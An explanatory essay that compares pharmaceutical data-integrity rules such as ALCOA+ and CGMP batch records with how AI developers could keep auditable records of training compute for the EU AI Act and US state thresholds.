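# Pharmaceutical data-integrity rules as a model for AI training records

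## Why training compute has to be established from records

In the pharmaceutical industry, data integrity means that the records of a medicine's manufacture and testing are complete, accurate and free of later tampering. Drug regulators have enforced detailed rules on this for decades because they judge a medicine largely by how it was made. AI regulators have recently come to depend on a model's history too, because several laws now attach duties to a model once its training computation passes a set amount. The evidence of how much computation was used consists mostly of logs and saved files that the developer keeps.

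In both fields, an outsider has to judge a product by its maker's written account. The drug rules do not apply to AI developers, but the comparison is worth making because drug regulators have long experience with makers who wrote false accounts.

### What a training run leaves behind

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a program combines with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random. During a training run, software on a cluster of chips feeds examples through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with further examples many thousands of times. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the typical length of a full run at two to six months. Machines fail in that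 time, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters at that moment. A checkpoint often also includes the optimizer's state, the running figures that the training program uses to calculate its next adjustment.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format chips use for decimals. The threshold in European law is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

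The long first stage, pre-training, gives a model its general abilities. Developers then usually fine-tune it, training it further on smaller, more selective data so that, for example, it follows instructions or reasons better about mathematics. This later training once took a small share of the total compute, but Erben and colleagues put it at about 20 per cent for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and saw a possible shift in how developers divide their compute. Developers also merge the weights of several models into one, or train a new model on text that an older one generated. A released model therefore has a lineage, the chain of runs, checkpoints, merges and generated data from which it descends. Compute attribution means adding up the compute along this chain, under whatever rules decide which parts count, to determine how much belongs to the released model.

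A model's training compute cannot be determined from its finished weights alone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Anyone who has the weights file can count the parameters, but the file does not record the number of examples. If a developer trains two models of identical design, one on a trillion words and the other on fifteen trillion, the files will be the same size even though the second model took fifteen times as much computation.

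Testing the two models would show that one is better, which is a clue to how much compute each used. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate when a model performs unusually well for its reported compute. Test results could hardly do more than prompt an investigation, because training methods keep improving. A given level of performance takes less compute each year, and a developer with a suspiciously good model can always reply that its methods are better than other developers'.

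### Who asks for the figure

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed reporting duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. That presumption classes it as a model with systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, kept this threshold. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26 because they thought the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably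 pose no systemic risk.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the notification must include the information needed to show that the developer has crossed or will cross the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate their total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they allocate chips well in advance. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep tracking the model's compute throughout its life, including during later fine-tuning.

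The developer then sends fairly little information. The guidelines, which are not binding but which the Commission will follow in enforcement, mention in particular the amount of compute to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. They do not list the logs behind the estimate, though the Commission could ask for them.

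A separate duty extends to models trained with much less compute. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request, though some open-source models are exempt. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The documentation covers the computational resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumption.

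These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission can request information and access to a model, though the AI Office still prefers to begin with technical talks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Developers lack an agreed standard to work to. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to a code of practice instead.

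In the United States the usual figure is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A presidential order of October 2023 set a reporting duty at that level, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State legislatures then adopted the figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same number. Both laws use the count, along with a revenue test for the heavier duties, mainly to determine which developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the European presumption but not under either state law.

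Regulators can test a model itself, but a developer can estimate training compute before there is any model to test, and regulators can use that estimate to decide which models to examine first. A false figure could keep a model from being among them. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and Erben and colleagues think the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, whatever its compute, so a false figure does not guarantee that the model escapes designation.

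### The limits of comparing estimates

A developer might under-report a model's training compute or leave out a large run altogether. The most practical check that Erben and colleagues propose against under-reporting is to have the developer calculate the total twice, once from the hardware it used and once from the size of the model and its training data. If the results differed by more than about tenfold, or conflicted with the developer's other disclosures, the regulator would have evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also make its own estimate from the energy that the training consumed.

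The study acknowledges that this comparison "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting". The regulator would be checking the developer's information against more information from the developer. To verify it directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

A developer could fraudulently halve its reported training compute by halving the chip-hours in the hardware calculation and the training examples in the other, and the two results would agree as well as before. Energy figures help detect this only if they come from a meter that the developer does not control. The AI Act allows a developer that does not know its energy consumption to base the figure on its computational resources, which would make the check circular.

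Honest error makes it harder to attribute a mismatch to fraud because, according to Erben and colleagues, the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when nobody is lying. If a model actually needed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer who reported 9.0 × 10^24 would be off by exactly that factor, and the reported figure would put the model below the European threshold.

Cloud companies are a better source, since they hold billing and monitoring data on what their customers run. This evidence comes from outside the developer and could expose a gross understatement of compute. But Erben and colleagues list several difficulties. The evidence is less valuable where the developer and the cloud company are closely tied or the same firm. A developer could also split its training among several clouds. The simpler estimates give only an upper bound on the size of a run. Finally, around 75 per cent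 of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission would need foreign governments to cooperate there.

Outside experts wrote the study, and it does not represent the Commission's position, but its point about fraud hardly depends on who makes it. Comparing figures that all come from one party tests only whether they are consistent, and a careful liar can make false figures consistent. Rules about records might fill part of this gap. A total is a single number that can be changed in a moment, but a training run of several months produces a great many entries, from different people and machines at different times. Someone who wants to change the total afterwards has to change all the relevant entries so that they still fit together. How much harder that is depends on who can edit the entries and whether anyone outside holds a copy.

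### Why drug law looks at the making

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale in the United States and polices their manufacture. Its binding rules for factories, called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), are in parts 210 to 212 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover buildings, equipment, staff, ingredients, laboratory tests and, at length, records. FDA investigators inspect factories in the United States and abroad. They watch the work, read and copy records, and give management a written list of any objectionable conditions they observed. If the agency finds significant violations, it can send a public warning letter that describes them and demands correction.

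These rules rest on the legal concept of adulteration, which in American law has covered more than diluted or contaminated products since 1962. Under section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to manufacture it do not conform to current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). A batch can therefore pass every laboratory test and still be legally adulterated, and the FDA tells the public that such a violation does not necessarily mean there is anything wrong with the medicine.

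Drug regulators require manufacturing records because testing the finished drug proves rather little. Most tests destroy the sample, so a firm cannot test every tablet it sells. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a hundred were defective, a random sample of that size would have about a 63 per cent chance of including a bad one. If one in a thousand were defective, which still means 2,000 bad tablets, the chance would fall below 10 per cent. Tests also detect only what they are designed to detect. In 2007 and 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, reached American patients because the standard tests of the time could not distinguish the contaminant from the drug.

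So confidence in the 1,999,900 untested tablets depends on evidence that they went through the same sound process as the 100 that were tested, with the right ingredients in the right amounts, mixed for the right time in clean equipment. The batch record is that evidence. If somebody has falsified it, the tablets may well be fine, but neither the firm nor the FDA has good grounds for saying so.

An AI regulator depends on records more heavily for training compute than the FDA does for a tablet's strength and purity. A laboratory can measure strength and purity directly, though only in a few tablets at a time. Testing does not use up a model, and the result applies to every identical copy, but training compute is a fact about the past that no test of the weights measures.

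A drug factory makes the same product repeatedly by an approved process, whereas a frontier training run is often done once, and this difference affects almost every borrowing from the drug rules. The drug firm fixes its instructions before it makes any batch, and an inspector with a hundred earlier batches on file can spot one whose yield or mixing time is unusual. An AI developer also has a plan to compare the run against. In the schedule that Erben and colleagues describe, small scaling experiments take place two to six weeks before training, and the developer has settled the configuration and committed the chips by the last days before the start. But the plan is a forecast for a model that nobody has built before, and engineers may have good reasons to depart from it midway. Some developers could also be moving to continuous training, where a run has no clear beginning or end. For these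 reasons, an odd figure in a training log is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than one in a drug batch record.

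## The ALCOA+ attributes and what each would ask of a training record

An inspector with no similar runs to compare would have to judge a training log mostly by its qualities as a record. Drug regulators have a standard list of those qualities, known as ALCOA+. A record should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and also complete, consistent, enduring and available. The regulators had laboratory notebooks and instrument files in mind, so one can only infer what each attribute would require of an AI developer.

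### Where the list came from

Woollen (2010), in *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, describes how he came up with the first five letters of ALCOA+. He moved to the FDA's Office of Enforcement in the early 1990s and soon ran its programme for inspecting research studies, which required a lot of public speaking. He made up acronyms to help him remember his talks, and ALCOA was easy because it was also the name of a large aluminium company. He once put only the acronym on a slide because he was short of room, and someone in the audience asked what it stood for. After he had explained it enough times, people in the field began to use it. He does not remember the exact year. *Is Traceability the Glue for ALCOA, ALCOA+, or ALCOA++*, a column in the trade magazine Spectroscopy, gives a slightly different account that links the acronym to his training of fellow inspectors.

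Woollen traces the five ALCOA requirements to older FDA rules, especially the good laboratory practice regulations of 1978, which govern laboratory and animal studies of a product's safety. One paragraph of those regulations covers nearly all five by requiring staff to record data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, and to date and sign or initial each entry.

European regulators later added the other four attributes, which the plus sign stands for. A longer version, ALCOA++, adds "traceable". The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and its partners used ALCOA++ in their 2025 draft of documentation rules for drug factories, according to the commentary *EMA: Chapter 4 - new Requirements for GMP Documentation?*.

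The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a non-binding guidance document, uses only the original five attributes, but it differs less from ALCOA+ than that suggests. The guidance defines data integrity as completeness, consistency and accuracy, and the binding CGMP rules separately require lasting backups and access for inspectors. A footnote in the guidance matches each of the five attributes to particular clauses. For the other four, the table gives the closest clauses.

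| Attribute | What it means | US rule (21 CFR) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who made each entry and what it describes | 211.101(d), 211.122, 211.186, 211.188(b)(11) |
| Legible | A person can read it, including entries that someone later corrected | 211.180(e) |
| Contemporaneous | Someone, or some instrument, recorded the event as it happened | 211.100(b), 211.160(a) |
| Original | It is the first recording or a true copy of it | 211.180, 211.194(a) |
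| Accurate | It agrees with what happened | 211.22(a), 211.68, 211.188 |
| Complete | It includes failures, repeats and discarded results | 211.188, 211.194 |
| Consistent | Its dates, sequence and units agree throughout | No single clause |
| Enduring | It survives for as long as the firm must keep it | 211.68(b), 211.180 |
| Available | Inspectors can read and copy it | 211.180(c) |

### Who did it, when, and what the number means

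When workers make a batch of medicine, one person adds each ingredient, a second verifies it, and the record identifies both. If laboratory staff share a login, the record is no longer attributable because nobody can tell which of them acted. Woollen includes a second requirement that people easily forget: the data must also be traceable to their source, such as a particular study or instrument run.

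In AI training, that half matters more. Software writes almost every line of a training log, so most entries would carry the name of an automated account. People make far fewer entries, but theirs are the important ones. They record who approved the settings, who restarted the run after a crash, and who changed the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) halfway through. The automated lines need a run identifier above all, because chip-hours that aren't tied to a run can't be counted in any model's total.

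Legibility was first a requirement for handwritten records, where a worker who corrects an entry must leave the old one readable. For electronic records, the FDA requires firms to be able to produce human-readable copies. Many training logs are in formats that only particular software can open. A checkpoint is even harder to read, because without the code that defines the model it is a long list of numbers in an unknown arrangement. To keep its records legible, a developer would have to keep that code and the software for reading the logs for as long as it keeps the records.

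A readable number can still be meaningless without metadata, the contextual information needed to understand it. In the FDA's example, the number 23 is meaningless without its unit, milligrams. Other metadata include when the measurement was taken, who took it and which instrument they used.

A loss value in a training log needs the same kind of support. Loss measures the error that training reduces, and it depends on the test text and on how the code splits text into tokens, which are words and word fragments. A loss of 2.1 from one run may therefore be better or worse than a loss of 2.0 from another. If the log does not record the run, the code version and the time, readers cannot tell which stage of which model the value describes.

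If a training record doesn't specify what a token count measures, the compute figure calculated from it can be wrong. "Five trillion tokens" could be the size of the dataset or the amount of text the model processed. If it is the size of the dataset and the developer went through it three times, the model processed fifteen trillion tokens, and the compute is three times what "five trillion" would suggest. The FDA recommends that firms keep data with all the metadata needed to reconstruct the activity, and preserve the links between the two. An AI developer could accidentally break such a link by keeping a run's settings in a separate file and overwriting that file for the next run.

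The rule on timing is strict in drug laboratories. An analyst may not jot a reading on scrap paper, copy it into the notebook later and throw the paper away. The rule also affects chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and plots them as peaks. The FDA wants laboratories to save the data after each sample is injected into the machine, instead of at the end of a set. If the software saved only at the end, an analyst could discard a bad result before it was recorded.

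Training software meets this requirement well because it can log the loss and step number automatically every few seconds. Explanations are more likely to be recorded late. If a run stops overnight and the engineers resume it from an earlier checkpoint with different settings, their reasons may exist only in chat messages until somebody writes a report weeks later. The FDA treats an email that authorises the release of a batch as a CGMP record, open to its inspectors. By the same reasoning, the chat in which the team agreed to the restart would be part of the run's record.

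### Is a loss curve a true copy of a run log?

The original is the first recording of the data, and Woollen notes that people generally consider it the most accurate for that reason. The FDA accepts a true copy in its place, but whether a copy qualifies depends partly on whether the original is static or dynamic. A static record, such as a paper record or an image, is fixed. A dynamic record lets the user work with its contents. In a chromatography file, for example, an analyst can move the baseline and reprocess the data so that the peaks come out larger or smaller.

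When a balance or pH meter prints a slip as its original record, the firm must keep the slip or a true copy of it. A printout from an infrared spectrometer, which identifies substances by the light they absorb, is not enough, because analysts cannot reprocess it as they can the instrument's data file. The printout may also omit the part of the spectrum that would reveal a contaminant. According to the FDA, a true copy must preserve the content and meaning of the original, including its static or dynamic nature and the metadata needed to reconstruct the activity.

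Developers often include a loss curve, which plots the loss against the number of training steps, as a picture in a report. By the FDA's test, that picture is not a true copy of the run log. Plotting software often smooths the line and drops points, which can hide a brief jump in the loss, and whoever makes the picture chooses where it starts and stops. Even an unsmoothed curve would be poor evidence of compute, because the token counts, chip numbers and restart times are usually recorded elsewhere.

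An export of every logged value could qualify if it came with the run's identity, settings and code version. The file format could change, since the FDA allows this if the copy preserves the content and meaning and suitable software for reading it is readily available.

A checkpoint is dynamic in much the same sense as the chromatography file, because an engineer can load it and continue training. An exact copy keeps that property. If the developer strips out the optimizer's state to save space, the model will still run, but nobody can resume the training exactly where it stopped. Developers also convert weights to less precise numbers to make a model cheaper to run, so the file that customers use may be a poor substitute for the checkpoint it came from.

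The original record of a training run is harder to identify. The training program keeps a log, the cluster's scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) keeps another, and the machines have their own counters. A dashboard that collects figures from these is certainly not the first recording. Drug regulators have had similar trouble. Their European rules have lacked a clear definition of raw data. According to the commentary on the draft documentation rules, the new definition is likely to prompt discussion because it appears only in the glossary.

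### Accuracy, completeness and consistency

A drug firm has to check that its software calculates correctly for its intended use. In the FDA's example, a firm has thoroughly tested the platform on which it builds its electronic manufacturing instructions. It must also check each set of instructions, because a set can still contain a wrong calculation.

A token counter could go wrong in this way if it started again from zero whenever the run restarted. Suppose the run crashes at nine trillion tokens, resumes from that point and finishes at fifteen trillion. The last line of the log will show six trillion. Every entry is a correct count of the tokens since the last restart, but anyone who takes the last line as the total will underestimate it by more than half. The developer could find the fault by testing the counter on a short run with a deliberate restart and a known amount of data.

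Under drug rules, completeness means keeping data that people would rather throw away. Even when a laboratory has sound scientific reasons for rejecting a test result, the batch record must include the result and the investigation that justified rejecting it. Aborted injections belong in the record as well. The FDA wants to prevent an abuse it calls "testing into compliance," in which a laboratory tests sample after sample until one passes and reports only that one.

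AI developers have more ordinary reasons to delete records, such as a shortage of storage, but the effect on a compute total can be large. Suppose a training run is planned for 100,000 steps. At step 60,000 the loss rises out of control, so the engineers return to the checkpoint from step 50,000 and continue from there. The chips do 110,000 steps of work, but a log with the abandoned steps deleted shows only 100,000. If the steps in that log took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the full run took 1.045 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. The counting rules determine whether the abandoned steps count, but nobody can apply those rules to steps that are missing from the log.

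The drug industry uses bound notebooks with numbered pages to help keep records complete, because a missing page is obvious. A scheduler that numbered every job consecutively would do something similar for training runs.

The FDA includes consistency in its definition of data integrity but does not tie it to a specific clause. A factory's record would be inconsistent if it showed that workers pressed the tablets before the powder had dried. In a training log, the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step should equal the total token count, and a later checkpoint should have a later date. A program can check the whole log for these with little computation. Like the double calculation that Erben and colleagues proposed, these checks catch mistakes more readily than careful fraud.

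### Keeping the record and handing it over

CGMP rules require backups that are exact, complete and safe from alteration or loss. The FDA says that temporary copies made in case a computer crashes do not meet this requirement. Most checkpoints are temporary copies of this kind, and engineers may delete the older ones as the run goes on. A developer who wanted checkpoints to serve as records would have to choose some in advance and keep them separately.

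Training records would also need a retention period. A drug firm must generally keep its batch records for at least a year after the batch's expiry date, but models have no expiry date. A developer may also train new models from an old one long after withdrawing it from sale, which makes the old model's records part of the new models' history. It would probably be sensible to keep the records until the last model descended from the original is out of use.

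Inspectors may read and copy a drug firm's electronic records, and the firm must keep available any software needed to read them. Some AI developers keep their training logs with an outside tracking service. Under a similar rule, they would need to be able to produce those logs even after they changed supplier or the service closed.

"Traceable", the addition in ALCOA++, means that someone can follow a figure back through every calculation and change to the first recording. For a single batch of tablets, this adds little to the other attributes. It matters more for a released model, whose compute total depends on every run in its lineage. Each run can have an excellent log without any record linking it to the others. For compute attribution, traceability is very nearly the glue that holds the other attributes together, as the title of the Spectroscopy column suggests it might be.

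### Conflicts between attributes, and false records that pass

The attributes sometimes conflict. A complete log of the restarted run above covers steps 50,000 to 60,000 twice and so looks inconsistent, but removing the first pass would make it incomplete. Prompt recording can also make a record less accurate, since the first reading may be a mistake. Drug regulators deal with that by letting staff correct an entry as long as the original stays visible. A training log could similarly keep abandoned steps and mark that the run later went back.

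Availability is harder to reconcile with security. The AI Act requires the developer of a powerful model to protect its checkpoints from theft, and each copy that leaves the developer's premises adds to the risk. An inspector might therefore have to examine checkpoints there, on equipment the developer controls.

The more serious limitation is that a record can have nearly all of these qualities and still be false. Suppose a technician has to test a sample from batch B but instead tests one from batch A, which she knows will pass, and labels the result B. The entry carries her name and the correct time. It is the first recording, nobody alters it, and the firm keeps it safely for years. It lacks only accuracy, and an inspector could not tell that from reading it.

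A dishonest developer could do the same by changing the training program so that it logs only half the tokens it processes. Every entry would still be recorded on time, attributed to the right run, and kept intact. Security measures would make this slightly worse by certifying that nobody had altered the false numbers. The developer could also run part of the training under another project's name and leave that project out of the total, which would require no false entries.

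Woollen's account of accuracy shows how little the list can do about this. He calls accuracy an implied element of the laboratory rules, and the most direct reference he finds is the quality assurance unit's duty to check that the final report accurately reflects the raw data. That check compares one record with another. The preference for original records similarly assumes that people get things right, or at least try to, when they first write them down. That assumption fails for someone who intended to deceive from the start. Catching that person takes evidence from outside the record, such as a colleague who was in the room, what is left of the sample from batch B, or an electricity meter.

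### The draft European rules for AI in drug factories

Drug regulators have started to write rules for AI models, though only for models that help make medicines. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presented drafts of the documentation chapter, a revised Annex 11 on computer systems, and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. All three belong to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the European counterpart of CGMP. EMA's inspectors drafted them with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of drug inspectorates. Annex 22 began as part of the work on Annex 11, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026).

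PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as accepting or rejecting finished products. It covers only models with frozen parameters that always give the same output for the same input. The draft calls frozen models "static", a usage unrelated to static records. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

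Its most detailed requirements concern test data. The factory should document how it chose the data, verify the labels, and justify anything it leaves out. Nobody may use the test data to develop or train the model. Where the factory sets test data aside from a larger pool, the people who train the model should never have had access to the test data, and a log should capture every access and change. The factory should also record which test data it used, when, and how many times. That record would help expose a software version of testing into compliance, in which a developer tests a model repeatedly and reports the best score.

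The draft has much less on training data. The European Commission's summary says that the annex emphasises the quality of such data, but the text has no section on it. Under the draft, the factory should have documentation of the model's training and review it, even when an outside supplier trained the model. The draft doesn't mention run logs, checkpoints or the amount of compute. Its requirements are mostly meant to show that the finished model does its job, and tests can provide much of that evidence for a frozen model with repeatable outputs.

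A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* suggests that this leaves a gap. A consultant describes advising a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of deviations, which are departures from approved procedure. Staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. After several months, somebody compared the sites and noticed that one had never received a high rating. The tool's training data came from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The tool relied on words such as "sterile" and gave low or medium ratings when they were missing. This is a single anecdote, but checking the training record against the list of sites would have exposed the mismatch before anyone used the tool there.

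The public consultation ran until October 2025. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft annex, and in February industry groups asked the agency to allow language models in critical uses under a risk-based framework. The agency reopened the question with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event, its questions to experts included whether guardrails (controls that block or flag bad outputs) protect data integrity and traceability well enough, and how guardrails can keep working when the underlying model changes.

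None of this has yet changed the published text, which the EU has not adopted. In February EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, gives early 2027. On 25 November Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three documents as works in progress. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 instead has firms assess in seven steps whether a model is credible for a particular use (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*).

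If the final annex does allow language models, factories will find it harder to do without training records. Drapeau points out that a factory cannot show that its test cases were absent from a model's training data when another company assembled that data from the web and will not open it to inspection. The model might then score well only because it had memorised the answers. To rule that out, the factory would need the developer's record of what went into training, or at least a way to have someone search it.

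## Batch records and the record of a training run

Before a drug company makes a product, it writes a master record, which contains the approved instructions for making it. The company then keeps a batch record of what workers actually did each time they made the product, and an inspector can compare the two. AI developers' configuration files and run logs are rough equivalents, but Erben and colleagues note that companies may estimate their compute with less formal documentation and traceability than a regulator would require.

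### Instructions first, then the batch

*§ 211.186 Master production and control records*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires a firm to have a master record for each product and each batch size. The record lists every ingredient and its weight, the containers and labels, the manufacturing instructions, and the tests to do along the way. It also states the theoretical yield, which is the amount the recipe would produce without waste, and how far the real amount may differ before the firm must investigate. One person prepares, dates and signs the record by hand, and a second person independently checks and signs it.

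When the firm makes a batch, it starts the batch record with a copy of the master record, which someone checks, dates and signs. Workers then document each significant step as they go. eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* requires the record to include the dates, equipment, specific lots of ingredients and their weights, test results, labels, actual yield, and the people who performed and checked each step.

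If automated equipment performs a step, the record only has to identify the person who checked it. That exception would suit AI training, where software performs nearly every step. A person would have to sign to confirm that the run used the approved settings, but not for each of a hundred thousand parameter updates.

Firms get into trouble over incomplete batch records. A trade summary, *US FDA Warning Letters for inadequate Batch Records*, describes a Spanish company where an inspector found correction fluid, missing test results, and crossed-out entries with no signature, date or explanation. The FDA put the company on import alert, which allows officials to detain its products at the border without examining them. A Californian firm that had a contractor make its batches did no final review before deciding whether to release them. An AI developer that paid another company to do part of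 its training could easily make the same mistake.

### From a tablet back to its ingredients

Lot numbers connect these records. Under eCFR's *§ 210.3 Definitions*, a lot number must make it possible to trace the complete history of a batch, from manufacture to distribution. CFR's *§ 201.18 Drugs; significance of control numbers* applies the same idea to the number on the package label. If that number is wrong, the FDA may treat the drug as misbranded, which is itself a violation.

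If a patient complains about a discoloured tablet, an inspector can use the number on the bottle to find the batch record, which lists the lot of each ingredient. The firm's records for each lot give the supplier, the delivery date, the test results and, if known, the supplier's own lot number. The inspector can also work forwards from a bad lot to trace all the bottles that need recalling. Inventory records show every other batch that contains the lot, and distribution records show who received those batches.

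Each major piece of equipment has its own log, which lists the batches it processed in chronological order, so the same event appears in both the batch record and the equipment log. A cluster's job history could serve as a similar second record of a training run, and someone could compare its totals with those in the run's own record.

eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements* says a batch's records must be kept for at least one year after the batch expires, or three years after distribution for certain non-prescription medicines that have no expiry date. For an ingredient's records, the period runs from the expiry or distribution of the last lot of medicine that contains the ingredient. A similar rule would suit a base model that other models are built from.

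### The fields of a run record

The counterpart of the master record would be a run plan that the developer approves before training starts. It would list the model's parameter count, the datasets and the number of tokens from each, the code version, and the configuration. It would also state the expected compute and how far the run could depart from that figure before someone had to explain why. Developers should have most of this information by then. Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer's notification to the Commission include the expected training duration, the number and type of chips, how fully the run will use them, and the basic design of the model.

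The executed record would then follow the batch record closely, as the table shows. The right-hand column is an adaptation, and no regulator has adopted it.

| In the batch record | In the run record |
|---|---|
| Checked copy of the master record | Checked copy of the run plan, with the code version and configuration |
| Lot number | Run identifier |
| Lots and weights of ingredients | Parent checkpoint, dataset versions and tokens from each |
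| Equipment used | Cluster, type and number of chips |
| Dates of significant steps | Start and stop times |
| Test results during production | Loss and test scores at planned points |
| Departures and investigations | Restarts, rollbacks and changed settings, with reasons |
| People who performed and checked each step | People who launched, changed and checked the run |
| Actual yield | Tokens processed, compute used and output checkpoint |
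| No close equivalent | Data order and random seed |

The random seed is the number the software uses to generate its apparently random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. The seed and the data order do not affect the compute total and are useful mainly for repeating part of a run as a check.

The parent checkpoint matters most for compute attribution. For example, the American non-profit Ai2 built Tülu 405B on a model that Meta had already trained. One stage of Ai2's training used pairs of better and worse answers, and Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for Meta's model. If Ai2's record of that stage did not name a parent, it would account for roughly one part in 80,000 of the compute behind the finished model.

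Erben and colleagues would have developers record the chips allocated to each phase, the efficiency and duration of the training, the method of estimation and the model's architecture. Their list does not include the earlier run that produced the model being trained further. A developer could therefore supply everything on the list for a fine-tuning run and leave a regulator no way to find the much larger run before it.

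The entry for a restart or rollback should give the time, the checkpoint that the engineers resumed from, and the range of steps that they abandoned.

Drug law also has a partial answer for developers who train a model continuously. When a factory produces a medicine continuously, a lot can be the amount it makes in a particular period. A developer could likewise divide training into periods, such as weeks, and treat the last checkpoint from one week as the parent of the next week's run.

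The record is harder to complete when the parent model belongs to another company. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, points out that a company modifying someone else's model may not know how much compute went into it. Under the draft code of practice that the submission discusses, the original developer would disclose the figure only to the authorities. A drug firm doesn't know everything about its ingredients either, but it records the supplier and, where known, the supplier's lot number. An AI company could record the exact version of the model it started from, and the Commission could get the compute figure from the original developer.

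### Which compute belongs to a model

A run record shows what happened, but calculating training compute also requires a definition of which operations to count. The European Commission uses two. For a model with no systemic risk, training compute includes only the operations that directly contribute to updates of its parameters. To decide whether a model has crossed the 10^25 threshold, the developer must estimate cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

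Some of the disputed activities involve synthetic data, distillation or reward models. Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, often a stronger one. Those outputs may be soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, rather than just the token it chose. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. The table compares the Commission's guidelines with the recommendations of Erben and colleagues and gives the entry each rule would need.

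| Activity | Guidelines | Erben and colleagues' study | Entry needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Count | Count | Parent, number of parameters and tokens |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Generating model and job, samples made and kept |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out | Publisher, location and date |
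| Merging models | Count the training behind the combined weights | Count a shared base once and add each model's further training | Every parent and any common ancestor |
| Starting from existing weights | Count the earlier training | Count only the largest source model | Source models and their compute |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out, but count the work of producing soft labels | Teacher version and the outputs used |
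| Training a reward model | Leave out | Leave out, unless the two models train each other | Which model each job updated |
| Exploratory research | Leave out | Leave out | Purpose, and whether any output reached the model |
| Evaluations | Leave out | Leave out | Purpose, and whether any result became training data |

The two approaches can give very different totals. In an example from Erben and colleagues, a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each input. On a plain reading of the guidelines, the total is about 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count 10^25, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way but had seen no evidence that developers would.

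They are also less certain about synthetic data than the table suggests. They would leave it out because other developers can reuse it and auditors would struggle to tell which text came from a model. But they acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the recital.

A third proposal would count more than either. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting everything that went into developing the final system, including the training of teacher models and discarded branches. Otherwise a developer could put most of the compute into a teacher and report only the smaller amount used to train the student. The paper cites the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting teachers. The final guidelines exclude a teacher's training, although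 generating its private outputs would presumably count as synthetic data generation.

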